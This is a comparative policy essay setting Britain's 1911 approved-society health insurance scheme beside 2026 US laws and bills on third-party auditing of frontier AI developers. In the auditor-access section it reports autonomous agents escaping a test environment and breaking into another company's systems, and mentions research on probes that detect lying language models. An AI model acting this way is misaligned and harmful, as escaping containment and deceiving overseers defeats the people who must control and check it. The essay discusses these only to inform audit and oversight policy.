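# Britain's Approved Societies of 1911 and Competing AI Auditors: A Comparison

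## How the 1911 scheme worked and what an AI auditor does

Approved societies were private non-profit bodies that ran compulsory health insurance for British workers from 1912 to 1948. Workers required to insure could apply to the society of their choice. Each society paid its members when they were too ill to work, using money from a central public fund.

AI auditors are outside bodies that examine a company's AI models, safeguards or compliance with rules, and report what they find. Laws and bills of 2026 require regular audits of some frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. They leave the work to private auditors, whom the developer usually hires.

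In both arrangements, private intermediaries compete to do a public job. No published work seems to compare the two, so any parallel is an inference from two separate literatures.

### Friendly societies before 1911

A friendly society was a mutual-aid association. Members paid in regularly, and the society paid out when one of them fell sick or died. Parliament gave these societies legal protection in 1793, and over the next century they learned, often at their members' expense, how to stay solvent. They had to charge people more if they joined when older, keep records of sickness and deaths, and carry out a valuation every few years to check whether their funds exceeded their expected liabilities. At the end of 1911, friendly societies, trade unions and similar bodies reported about 8.2 million memberships and £54.7 million in funds. The number of people was smaller because many belonged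 to more than one body.

Many workers did not belong to a society. Societies often required a medical examination and usually turned away candidates over 40 or 45, and members who fell behind with their payments dropped out. Those who remained were on the whole the healthier and steadier part of the working class. The case for compulsory insurance was that the people most likely to need sick pay were therefore the least likely to have it.

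David Lloyd George, the Chancellor of the Exchequer (Britain's finance minister), visited Germany in 1908, where sickness insurance had been compulsory since 1883. He brought a British bill to Parliament in May 1911 and put the existing societies in charge of cash benefits. In 1926 the Royal Commission on National Health Insurance, an official inquiry, explained that friendly societies and trade unions already included about one-third of the people the scheme would cover. The Commission thought a scheme that ignored them would have had "but little prospect of successful survival".

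The Commission inferred the motive some fifteen years after the event, as its phrase "it was evidently felt" shows. But the politics of 1911 support the inference. Many societies and unions opposed the plan at first, and Lloyd George won most of them over to a scheme in which they had a large part.

Two-thirds of the people the scheme would insure did not yet belong to a society, so somebody had to recruit them. Alongside the friendly societies and unions, the Royal Commission listed employers' provident funds and societies formed by industrial assurance companies, the commercial insurers that sold small life policies door to door.

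### One man's ninepence

The *National Insurance Act 1911* required nearly all employed people aged sixteen and over to be insured, except non-manual employees earning more than £160 a year and some groups with cover of their own. It took effect in July 1912 and soon covered some fourteen million people. The worker put in 4d a week, the employer 3d and the state 2d. Lloyd George promoted this as "ninepence for fourpence", which describes roughly who bore the cost but poorly describes how the money moved. (Twelve pence, written d, made a shilling, written s, and twenty shillings made a pound.)

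A carter of thirty on ordinary wages who joined a society in the summer of 1912 had a contribution card. Each week his employer bought a 7d stamp, stuck it on the card and deducted 4d from the carter's wages. The employer paid the other 3d, which the *National Insurance Act 1911* forbade him to recover from the worker. For a woman the stamp cost 6d, split equally between her and her employer. Low-paid workers paid less. A man of twenty-one or over who earned no more than 1s 6d a day, without board and lodging, paid nothing, while his employer paid 6d and Parliament added a penny.

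According to the Royal Commission, the stamp money went from the Post Office to the government departments in charge of insurance, rather than to the carter's society. The society used its members' stamped cards as vouchers to claim "credits" in the departments' books, and the departments periodically issued it cash to pay benefits. Officers of small societies, who were used to collecting contributions in cash and spending them directly on the sick, found this irksome.

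The Insurance Commissioners, whom the Treasury appointed to run the scheme, controlled the central pool, the National Health Insurance Fund. Before crediting the 7d to the carter's society, they held back one penny and five-ninths to cover the extra cost of older entrants. Everyone who entered in the first year paid the same flat rate, which was enough for a worker who started at sixteen but too little for a man of thirty, who had fewer healthy years of paying ahead of him. Without a correction, every society would have wanted young members and tried to avoid older ones. So the Act credited each society with a sum on paper, called a "reserve value", for every member who joined at seventeen or older, and the Commissioners used the money they held back to fund these sums over many years.

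This left five pence and four-ninths to the society's credit. The state's 2d was a share of what the scheme spent, not a weekly payment into the fund, so the state paid nothing in a week when nobody drew anything. According to an official leaflet, the National Health Insurance Commission (England)'s *National Insurance Act, 1911* (1912), the state contributed 2d "towards every ninepence expended" on benefits and their administration.

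The 1 5/9d that the Commissioners held back from a man's 7d was two-ninths of it, the same fraction as the state's share of the cost. For women, the state bore a quarter of the cost, and the Commissioners held back a quarter of 6d. Leaving interest aside, the society's remaining 5 4/9d for a man, topped up by the state at the rate of 2d for every 7d, paid for 7d of benefits and administration. So in the early years the carter's stamp bought sevenpence-worth, and an amount equal to the state's share went to clear the cost of admitting older workers on equal terms. The full ninepence-worth would come only when that debt was gone, and the *National Insurance Act 1911* promised that Parliament would then extend the benefits.

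Suppose the carter falls ill in the spring of 1913. He qualifies for benefit because he has been insured for more than twenty-six weeks and has at least twenty-six stamps. He notifies his society, which pays him 10s a week (7s 6d for a woman) from the fourth day of incapacity, for up to twenty-six weeks. His employer owes no stamp for any week the carter spends wholly on sick pay, and the gap does not count as arrears. If he is still unfit after the twenty-six weeks, he moves to disablement benefit of 5s a week, provided he has been insured for two years by then. In some later summaries the man's sickness benefit is halved after thirteen weeks, but it is 10s throughout in the Act's schedule and in a summary from the time, the U.S. Bureau of Labor's *British National Insurance Act, 1911* (1912).

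Ten shillings is about seventeen weeks of stamps. The scheme could pay it only because most members were well in most weeks, and because somebody checked that claimants were really ill.

The society also paid a maternity benefit of 30s on the birth of a child. Local Insurance Committees, not the society, arranged doctors, medicines and treatment for tuberculosis, and the carter chose his own doctor from the committee's list. If a valuation showed a surplus, the society could offer members additional benefits, such as dental treatment or higher sick pay. Workers who belonged to no society paid into a Post Office fund instead.

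The approved societies were financed mainly by compulsory contributions from workers and employers, which passed through a public fund under public control. These contributions covered seven-ninths of the cost for men and three-quarters for women. Parliament supplied the rest, plus the pennies for the low-paid and the salaries of the Commissioners' staff. The common shorthand that the state paid the societies is therefore imprecise. The distinction matters for any comparison because the state controlled the release of all the money but supplied only the smaller part.

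### What an AI auditor examines

An AI auditor pays no benefits and collects no contributions. Its product is a judgement about a company.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, give the fullest account of what that judgement should cover. They define an audit as verification and evaluation, both drawing on information that the public cannot see. Verification means checking whether a particular claim by the developer is true, such as how much computing power it says it used to train a model. Evaluation means assessing the company's systems and practices against a standard, which may be a law, industry practice or the company's own policy. They wrote that frontier AI auditing did not yet exist by that definition, although a handful of recent reviews met the lowest grade of their scheme.

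That was the position in December 2025. A year later, six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have promised the White House that they will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The promises are voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

For Brundage and colleagues the subject of an audit is harm that a developer's action or inaction can cause. They sort it into four kinds:

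- deliberate misuse, such as a criminal using a model to mount a cyberattack;
- behaviour that nobody intended, such as an AI agent deleting critical files;
- failures of information security, above all theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model;
- harms that grow out of people's dealings with AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement to self-harm.

To judge these, the auditor has to examine the models and the software around them, the computing hardware and how the company allocates it, and the company's governance, including who decides on a release and how staff respond to an incident.

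An AI auditor needs to look beyond any single model because it can assess that model correctly and still misjudge the company. A developer runs many models at once, and an auditor who examines a well-guarded public chatbot learns little about an internal research version with wider permissions. A new tool or a looser filter can change what a system does even when the underlying model stays the same, so last month's finding may no longer hold. And a thief who copies the weights can run them without any of the protections on the public product. Brundage and colleagues conclude that the whole company is the proper unit of audit. Their argument is persuasive about where risk comes from, but auditing a whole company is a very large job, and few people can do it.

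The first American state law to require such audits gives them a narrower scope. From 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a large frontier developer in Illinois must hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance with the act and assess its internal controls. The act requires developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they will manage catastrophic risks. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes the audit as a check that companies keep to their own standards.

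A company can comply fully with a weak standard. Some developers had separated compliance from adequacy in their own commitments before the law came in. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored companies' promises, found that Anthropic committed to roughly annual outside reviews but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". OpenAI promised outside checks of its security controls and outside stress tests of its safeguards, but not an audit of whether it followed its framework. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI said they might use outside experts but did not commit to an audit. Several of these companies have since promised more, but whether a company did what it said is still a different question from whether that is safe enough, and readers can easily mistake an audit's answer to one for an answer to the other.

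### How an audit differs from a developer's own tests

Developers test their own models heavily. They measure dangerous capabilities, pay people to try to break the safeguards, and publish long reports on the results. They also know far more about their systems than any outsider, so the case for an outside auditor cannot rest on better technical knowledge alone.

The case for outside auditing rests mostly on incentives. The company that judges whether a model is safe enough to release also gains from releasing it, and Brundage and colleagues describe how this can put pressure on safety teams to narrow their questions or sign off early. They add that even without this pressure, close-knit teams stop seeing certain possibilities. An outsider with no access has no conflict of interest but little information. An audit tries to give an independent outsider the information that an insider has.

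In the spring of 2026, for example, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed a risk report published by Anthropic. The report argued that Claude Opus 4.6, and any less capable Anthropic model, posed a very low risk of causing catastrophe by automating research and development. METR used material that Anthropic had not made public, and the original version of its review concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR did not find that the risk was high. Judging whether evidence supports a claim is different from running another test, and a developer is badly placed to judge its own evidence.

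The boundary is sometimes unclear. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) treats auditing as one of several closely related ways for outsiders to assess, evaluate or verify AI systems. It also warns that it remains "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that measure what the assessor wants to measure. If an outside auditor uses the developer's tests, any faults in those tests will affect the audit too.

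### What access the auditor needs

How much an audit can establish depends on what the developer lets the auditor see. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lowest, an auditor spends a few weeks to a few months on one system, querying several versions of the model, switching safety filters on and off, reading a limited set of internal documents and interviewing key staff. The next level takes months at least and adds a partial view of the model's internals, samples of training and testing logs, records of past decisions and interviews across the company. Audits at these two levels can catch mistakes but are less likely to catch fraud. The third level involves years of continuous oversight with full access to every model. The fourth is meant to detect active deception with the kind of confidence a treaty would require. As of January 2026, the top two levels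 were not yet feasible.

The timing of an auditor's access matters as well as its depth. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues against the older practice of giving outsiders the finished model shortly before its release. By then the company may have been using the model internally for a long time, and much of the danger lies in the procedures around the model, which tests of the model alone cannot reveal. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is becoming an evaluator that works inside AI companies, but the paper's main example is strong. In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, well before the stage at which outsiders usually got access.

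External investigators can get very little access even after a serious incident. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the only external investigation of this incident consisted of three researchers working for six days in OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

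The same paper asks whether more access always makes a better audit. The researchers trained small neural networks, "probes", to act as auditors, and varied how far each probe could see into a model, how many queries it could make and how large it was. They set three tasks:

- Estimating how differently a model treats two groups of people, across 1,650 small classifiers. Here more queries and larger probes mattered more than a view of the internals.
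- Detecting whether a developer had reported a model's real answer or substituted its answer to a different input, across 1,500 small classifiers. Here access to the internals was decisive.
- Detecting lies by four large language models. A look at one internal layer made most of the difference, and further layers added little. When the probes met kinds of lie they had not trained on, deeper access did not always help.

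Most of the models in these experiments were tiny, and a better probe might do more with the same resources, so the results indicate the direction of the effects but not their size. They are still useful for writing access rules. They suggest that the right amount of access depends on what the auditor is looking for, and that the case for letting the auditor inspect the model's internals is strongest when the fear is that the developer will tamper with the evidence.

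At the end of 2026, auditors' access varies from company to company. The Illinois law will entitle auditors to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication. Until the law takes effect, developers set the terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces "employee-like access" for a team from METR. It explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but finds that they have less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive pledged in September. More than a hundred researchers and leaders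 of organisations have signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which asks every frontier developer to open its incidents, training, deployment and safeguards to outside evaluators, and asks those evaluators to disclose what access they had.

### Who does what in each system

An approved society administered benefits. It was not an auditor, and the Treasury appointed auditors to examine its own books. It did have to check that a member claiming 10s a week was unfit for work, but only as part of paying benefits. It resembles an AI auditor in that each is a private body to which the state leaves a public task, and each depends for its business on being chosen, though who does the choosing differs sharply.

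| | Approved societies under the 1911 Act | AI auditors in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the system protects | Insured persons, against the cost of sickness | The public, including people who never use the developer's products |
| Who chooses the intermediary | The insured person, though a society could refuse an applicant | Usually the developer |
| Who pays | Workers and employers through compulsory contributions, with a smaller share from Parliament | Usually the developer |
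| Who comes under inspection | Members who claim sick pay, and the society itself | The developer |
| Who supervises the intermediary | The Insurance Commissioners, with Treasury auditors for the accounts | No settled body; proposals differ |

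## Who may enter: approving societies and licensing AI auditors

Entering the 1911 scheme was easy. A society had to meet a few conditions on its constitution and handling of money, and more than two thousand in England did so. Over half of them had given up the work by the end of 1923. The American laws and bills of 2026 range from no entry test for AI auditors in Illinois to a demanding federal licence that so far exists only in a bill.

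### Conditions of approval in 1911

Under the *National Insurance Act 1911*, the Insurance Commissioners could approve a society only if it was not run for profit and its constitution put it under the "absolute control" of its members. The members, or delegates they elected, had to be able to choose and remove the governing committee. Honorary members could not vote on insurance business.

A society also had to give security, in an amount the Commissioners set, in case its officers stole or misused the scheme's money. The more money a society handled, the more security it gave, and one that only claimed back what it had already spent gave none. Finally, a society's rules for governing itself had to satisfy the Commissioners.

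The Act's definition of a society covered any body registered under an Act of Parliament, which on a plain reading includes companies. Such a body could set up a separate section for state insurance, and only that section had to be non-profit and controlled by its members. A commercial insurer could therefore set up a non-profit approved society and keep profiting from its life policies. The condition applied to the written constitution, not to whether members actually used their control.

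Employers' staff provident funds could enter on special terms. An employer who guaranteed a fund's solvency, or paid a substantial part of its benefits, could hold up to a quarter of the seats on its committee. The fund had to let members leave for another society, and had to keep a member who left the job if his health was too poor for another society to accept him. The employer could not make membership a condition of employment.

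None of these conditions tested whether a society's officers could do the work. The Commissioners could even approve a society before it met the requirements and give it time to meet them.

### The minimum size that disappeared

The first draft of the 1911 bill required a society to have at least 10,000 insured members. According to the Royal Commission on National Health Insurance, this minimum disappeared before the bill became law, and any body of insured persons could apply, "however small in number".

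Arithmetic supports a minimum membership. If one member in five claims sick pay in a year, and members fall ill independently, a society of *n* members expects *n*/5 claims, with a standard deviation (roughly, the usual gap between the expected and actual numbers) of √(*n* × 0.2 × 0.8). A society of fifty expects 10 claims, give or take 2.8, so an ordinary year can differ from the forecast by 28 per cent. A society of 5,000 expects 1,000 claims, give or take 28, which is under 3 per cent. A tiny society could therefore run short of money through bad luck, even if it was well managed. The rate of one in five is only an example, and an epidemic would break the assumption of independence, but luck matters more in a small society whatever the rate.

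The Act as passed required societies with fewer than 5,000 insured members to share part of their surpluses and deficiencies at each valuation, either within an association they had formed or with the other small societies in their county. A society with a surplus put a third of it into the pool. A society with a deficiency could draw three-quarters of the shortfall from the pool, or more if those in charge of the pool agreed, provided the pool had enough money. Any money left over went back to the societies with surpluses.

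If one society had a surplus of £300 and its only partner had a deficiency of £80, the first would pay in £100, the second would draw £60, and the unused £40 would go back to the first. The second would have to find its remaining £20 itself, for example through a levy on its members or lower sick pay.

Pooling protected small societies from bad luck but did little about bad management. The group had no power over how each society ran itself. It could only refuse, with the Commissioners' consent, to cover a deficiency caused by maladministration.

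### Over two thousand approvals, then a long retreat

The Royal Commission found that far more societies won approval than anyone had planned for, with over 2,200 approved in England alone within six months of the scheme's start. The Act passed in mid-December 1911 and took effect in July 1912, so the Commissioners had at most about thirteen months to approve them, or roughly forty a week. At that pace, they can hardly have looked far beyond each society's rules.

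By the end of 1923, 1,192 of the 2,208 societies approved in England (54 per cent) had stopped administering the Act. The Commission attributed this mainly to the officers of the smaller societies, who were irked by the new accounting and had to meet a "standard of precision and promptitude" that came with an Act of Parliament. Many decided that the job was beyond them, and their societies could not find enough replacements among their own members. These societies transferred their engagements to other societies, which took over their members and the duty to pay them.

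On this account, most societies that left had given up rather than gone bankrupt or been expelled. The official inquiry offered this as a general explanation, looking back over a decade, and did not count each society's reasons, so the share that left for other causes is uncertain. Departures were at least legally orderly, since a society could not dissolve without the Commissioners' consent.

By the time of the Commission's report, 886 societies remained in England, 94 in Scotland and 40 in Wales. They still varied greatly in size. Seventy of the English societies had fewer than a hundred members, while 24 had more than 50,000, and two of those had over a million each. Thirty-one societies worked through a total of 6,887 branches, so nearly eight thousand separate units were still running the scheme.

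The Act screened societies for profit-making, dishonesty and undemocratic rules, but not for whether they had people able to do the administration. The lack of such people drove most societies out.

### Illinois: a compulsory audit without a licence

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois audit law, on 6 July 2026. Its audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 and applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A company that crosses the threshold later has ninety days to hire an auditor.

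The developer chooses the auditor and pays it. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But the audit provisions create no licence or register, and no official has to confirm before the work starts that the auditor meets these conditions.

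The act also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In financial accounting, that phrase refers to a settled body of rules. Frontier AI has nothing comparable yet, so in the first years the developer and its auditor will probably decide between themselves what counts as competent work.

The auditor's report must give findings on compliance and internal controls and explain any material departure from the act's rules on safety frameworks. It must also name everyone who worked on the audit, set out their conflicts of interest and describe the method. The lead auditor signs it. To protect its secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and may forbid note-taking or copying.

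The audit report goes to the developer, which has thirty days to publish a summary and a redacted copy and to send that copy to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), no provision explicitly gives any state body a right to the unredacted version. But one clause exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators seem to have expected that some would reach officials anyway.

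A clean report shows that the developer has met a legal duty, but it does not give the developer a certificate or protection in court. Breaches of the act can cost up to $1 million the first time and $3 million if repeated.

### California: a register for everyone and a title for some

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California bills on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 controls who may sell certain audits, and SB 813 lets the state pick out auditors with proven expertise. Neither bill requires developers to buy an audit.

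According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California from 1 January 2029 without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. A covered audit is one that assesses the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. To register, an auditor supplies its name and contact details, the laws it audits against, any certifications it holds, a description of up to 500 words and an operating procedure that cites the standards it uses. It also pays an annual fee, which may not exceed the cost of running the register. There is no examination, and the public register must carry a notice that the state does not endorse anyone on it.

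The real conditions apply once the auditor is at work:

- It may not have a financial, business or employment tie that would reasonably impair its independence, though ordinary payment for the audit does not count as one.
- It may not audit anything that it designed, built or ran for the client.
- Its staff may not seek or accept a job with the client while they are working on the audit.
- It may not assign anyone who, in the previous twelve months, worked for the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
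- Its team must together have the knowledge and skills for the job.

An earlier version of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with a client in the twelve months after an audit, but that rule was dropped. Licensed accountants and accountancy firms can satisfy the independence rules by following their profession's standards.

The auditor gives its report to the client, and the law does not require anyone to publish it. The report must describe the audit's limits, including any gaps in evidence or access. The auditor keeps the supporting documents for ten years.

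SB 813 adds a higher, optional status for AI auditors, that of independent verification organization (IVO). The Government Operations Agency must set criteria for designating IVOs by 1 January 2028. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the agency to consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system and choose sound methods, whether it has enough technical experts, and whether it manages its conflicts of interest. Applicants must disclose the tests and methods they plan to use. An IVO may charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, but its payment may not depend on the outcome. Each year it reports to the agency and the Legislature on its methods, governance and funding, but it does not have to give them its findings about particular companies.

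SB 813 passed, although some commentary describes it as a failed bill, but it lost the provision that had made it controversial. The version history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an early draft gave certified developers a "rebuttable presumption" of reasonable care. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have begun by assuming that the developer had been careful, and the injured person would have had to prove otherwise. Under the final law, an audit done to a standard identified under the act is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. This rule depends on the standard used and does not mention who performed the audit, so hiring a designated IVO gives a developer no explicit advantage over hiring another auditor who applies the same standard.

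Legislators also dropped a proposed state commission. As of July 2026, the bill still created the commission to write two sets of standards, one for minimum compliance and a stricter one for advanced safety. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) called the IVOs in that version "effectively super-auditors" who could judge whether a system went beyond the legal minimum. Technology trade associations opposed it. Under the enacted version, the agency is to identify existing standards instead of writing its own, with help from working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

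The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the law as a voluntary framework. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that she expects it to be a first step towards a system with "more required or expected audits". For now, California regulates AI auditors without requiring any frontier developer to hire one.

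### Connecticut's pilot and Virginia's study

Connecticut chose a small trial under *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026), which became law in May 2026. The Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five organisations to verify compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy (Connecticut General Assembly, official analysis, 2026). The pilot begins on 1 July 2027, according to the audit firm BABL AI, and runs for four years, according to Pluribus News' *Conn. set to launch first state AI safety testing program*.

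AI companies take part voluntarily and can earn a seal of approval. Fathom, a nonprofit that welcomed the pilot and also sponsored SB 813, says verification also gives a company evidence to defend itself in private lawsuits, which is meant to attract volunteers. A University of Connecticut institute will evaluate the pilot and recommend whether to make it permanent. Fathom describes the benchmark as standards for "risk mitigation and harm prevention", which sounds broader than the description in the official analysis. The difference matters because an organisation that can check compliance with a privacy law may not know how to judge a frontier model's danger.

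Virginia has no entry rules for auditors yet, because its legislature replaced a proposed licence with a study. As introduced, according to VPAP's *SB384* (2026), the bill would have let organisations apply to the state's information technology agency for an IVO licence. The enacted version, the Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026), orders that commission to evaluate whether such a framework is feasible, considering existing standards, current methods of testing whether safeguards work, the practice of other states and the cost.

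### The federal bill: two kinds of auditor

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) would go furthest. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported that its sponsors drew it from a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, and introduced it on 23 July. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action since the bill's referral to two House committees that day. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in mid-September that none of those eleven bills had reached the House floor either. If the FRONTIER Act does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

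The bill divides developers by size, measured over the previous three years. A "large" developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework. The audit rules closely follow those of Illinois. The developer hires and pays a competent third party, neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor needs no licence.

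A "very large" developer, one that has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development, would need both the compliance audit and a continuing assessment by a licensed IVO. An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post, would grant the licences. The IVO would judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards are adequate, which the bill defines as ensuring that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is much harder than checking whether a company kept its promises, because the assessor has to estimate both the probability of rare disasters and the value of the model.

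To obtain a licence, an organisation would submit a plan covering its tests and methods, how it will keep them up to date, how it will recommend and follow up corrections, and who will do the work. The Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses reach the acceptable level. Read literally, the second requirement would make an assessor guarantee a result that only the developer can deliver.

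The developer would still choose and hire its IVO, but it would not control who sees the report. At least every six months, the IVO would report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer would have fourteen days to say what it will do about any recommended corrections, and the IVO would have another seven to judge whether that is enough. The public would get a redacted copy, while the Under Secretary and the Attorney General could ask for the full one. The bill is less clear about the yearly compliance audit. Under one clause, the Under Secretary would receive the redacted report, but another requires the developer to send an unredacted copy of anything it redacts for publication.

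Under these provisions, nobody could sue a licensed IVO over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, except for wilful misconduct that led to death or serious injury. A favourable assessment gives the developer no immunity from lawsuits. The IVO's immunity removes an obstacle to entry, since one catastrophe could otherwise bankrupt any assessor, but it also removes a reason for it to be careful.

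The bill would override much of the state law on the subject. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* says states could not impose new substantive duties on developers concerning third-party audits of catastrophic risk, and names the Illinois act as one of the laws the bill targets.

| Law or bill | Must a developer have an audit? | Who admits the auditor? | What does the audit earn the developer? |
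|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, yearly from 2028, if large | Nobody | Compliance with the act |
| California AB 1405 | No | State register, without an examination | Nothing specified |
| California SB 813 | No | State agency, by optional designation | Evidence that a court may weigh |
| Connecticut pilot | No | State department, for up to five bodies | A seal of approval and evidence in lawsuits |
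| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Yes, yearly, if large | Nobody | Compliance with the act |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment | Yes, continuing, if very large | Under Secretary of Commerce, by licence | Compliance with the act |

### Open entry and scarce expertise

The problem in 1912 was that too many weak societies entered, whereas in 2026 there seem to be too few qualified AI auditors. The evidence for this shortage is indirect, because nobody appears to have counted the organisations that could audit a frontier developer well.

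The best evidence that auditors may be scarce is in the FRONTIER Act itself. A very large developer's duty to hire an IVO would begin a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one "with capacity to accept an engagement", which suggests the drafters did not expect plenty of applicants. The bill would also require Congress's audit office to report every year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and what keeps others out. Anthropic's proposal for federal rules, quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, also includes steps to increase the supply of independent evaluators. Anthropic would buy these services and so has an interest in more sellers, but it also knows better than most how hard they are to find.

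The small societies of 1912 failed mainly because they could not find enough capable officers. Open entry had let them start work without such people but had not increased the supply, and the shortage came to light over the next decade as the societies gave up. If Illinois developers may hire anyone who presents as competent, a shortage of expertise could take the same form there, with many auditors in the market but only a few able to do the job. This is an inference from the 1911 case, since AI auditors have barely begun work.

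However, a weak AI auditor would be harder to detect than a weak approved society. An officer who could not manage the vouchers soon knew it, and members noticed when their sick pay was late. An auditor that misses a dangerous capability hands over a report that looks like any other. The mistake may cause no visible harm for years, and the auditor may not know it made one, so it would have little reason to leave the market the way struggling societies did. Open entry therefore looks riskier for AI audits than it was for sickness insurance, and the case for testing ability before entry is stronger.

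Despite their similar wording, the laws differ on who judges an auditor's competence. The Illinois law and AB 1405 leave that to the auditor or its client. SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act require an official to judge it before an auditor gains the title, although the title is optional under SB 813.

A strict licensing test works only if real organisations can pass it. If the Under Secretary found no applicant good enough, the duty to hire an IVO would never begin, and the largest developers would face only the compliance audit. If one small organisation qualified, all of those developers would have a year to hire an IVO, and they would have to share that one unless others qualified in time.

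Connecticut's cap of five may not exclude any capable organisations if there are few of them, and it keeps the trial small enough for a university to study each participant. The cap would matter more if the pilot became permanent and the field grew, because the five approved firms would then have a reason to want to keep it.

Another possible filter is a minimum size, as in the 1911 draft. A threshold of 10,000 members would probably have kept out many of the societies that later gave up, but also small friendly societies whose co-operation Lloyd George needed. The case for a size rule is weaker for AI auditors, because size protected societies against chance variation in claims, a risk auditors don't carry. A team of twenty specialists may also be better than an accountancy firm of thousands.

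The FRONTIER Act has a more promising way to include small specialists. An IVO could subcontract part of an assessment, such as testing a model's knowledge of biological weapons, while remaining fully responsible for the whole. The IVO would therefore choose who does the work it answers for. Under the pooling of 1911, by contrast, small societies shared each other's deficits but had no say in each other's management.

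Parliament's practice of approving a society on condition that it improve within a set time could also suit a young profession. A provisional licence, limited at first to one developer or one type of risk, would let an auditor gain experience before auditing a whole company. None of the 2026 texts plainly provides for this, although officials writing the detailed rules in California or Washington might be able to add it.

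Illinois's audit duty begins on 1 January 2028, and the first audits fall due that year. California has until the same day to publish its IVO criteria, and its register need not open until a year later. The first developers required by law to have an audit will probably choose an auditor before any state has published a list of those it considers qualified for frontier work.

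## Who chooses the intermediary and who pays it

A worker in 1912 chose the society that would support him when he fell ill, while a large frontier developer in Illinois will choose the auditor that reports on its conduct. Supporters of both arrangements rely on choice to maintain the intermediary's standards, but workers and developers want different things from an intermediary. Workers at least wanted what the scheme existed to provide, although they knew little about the societies and found it hard to switch.

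### Choosing among hundreds of societies

An insured person could belong to only one approved society at a time but had many to choose from. In *Approved Societies* (1942), part of his government report on social insurance, the economist William Beveridge counted 437 societies with members in Liverpool, 396 in Glasgow and 241 in Norwich. Of the Glasgow societies, 97 had only one member in the city.

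The choice of society could affect a worker's income for years, because contributions were uniform but additional benefits varied between societies. Yet Beveridge found that nobody supplied organised, disinterested information about the societies, and he thought no official body could. An official guide would have favoured some societies and seemed to criticise others, when the state had to let them all compete on equal terms.

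In *The future of National Insurance*, A G (1913) put the number of canvassers working for the industrial assurance companies at over 80,000 and accused them of tricking other societies' members into transferring. A G was a friendly society official and therefore a competitor, but complaints about agents had begun before the scheme did. In June 1912, according to Hansard (1912), the official record of Parliament, an MP asked whether agents were claiming that the government had sent them and that anyone who refused to sign a membership form faced a £10 fine. The Treasury minister Charles Masterman replied that similar allegations had appeared in the press, and that the societies and companies had promised to dismiss any agent proved to have done this.

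### The cost of changing society

A worker who wanted to change societies could apply to another one. If it accepted him, his old society had to pay it a "transfer value", a sum representing the old society's future liability for him. Without that payment, societies would have had little reason to accept older workers. But the *National Insurance Act 1911* let the old society keep the money if it proved that he had left without its consent and that it had reasonable grounds for refusing consent.

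A bigger obstacle appeared once valuations began to show surpluses. A worker who changed societies lost the additional benefits of his old one. According to the Royal Commission on National Health Insurance, he could share in the new society's additional benefits only from the start of the fifth year after the year in which he joined, a wait of four to five years.

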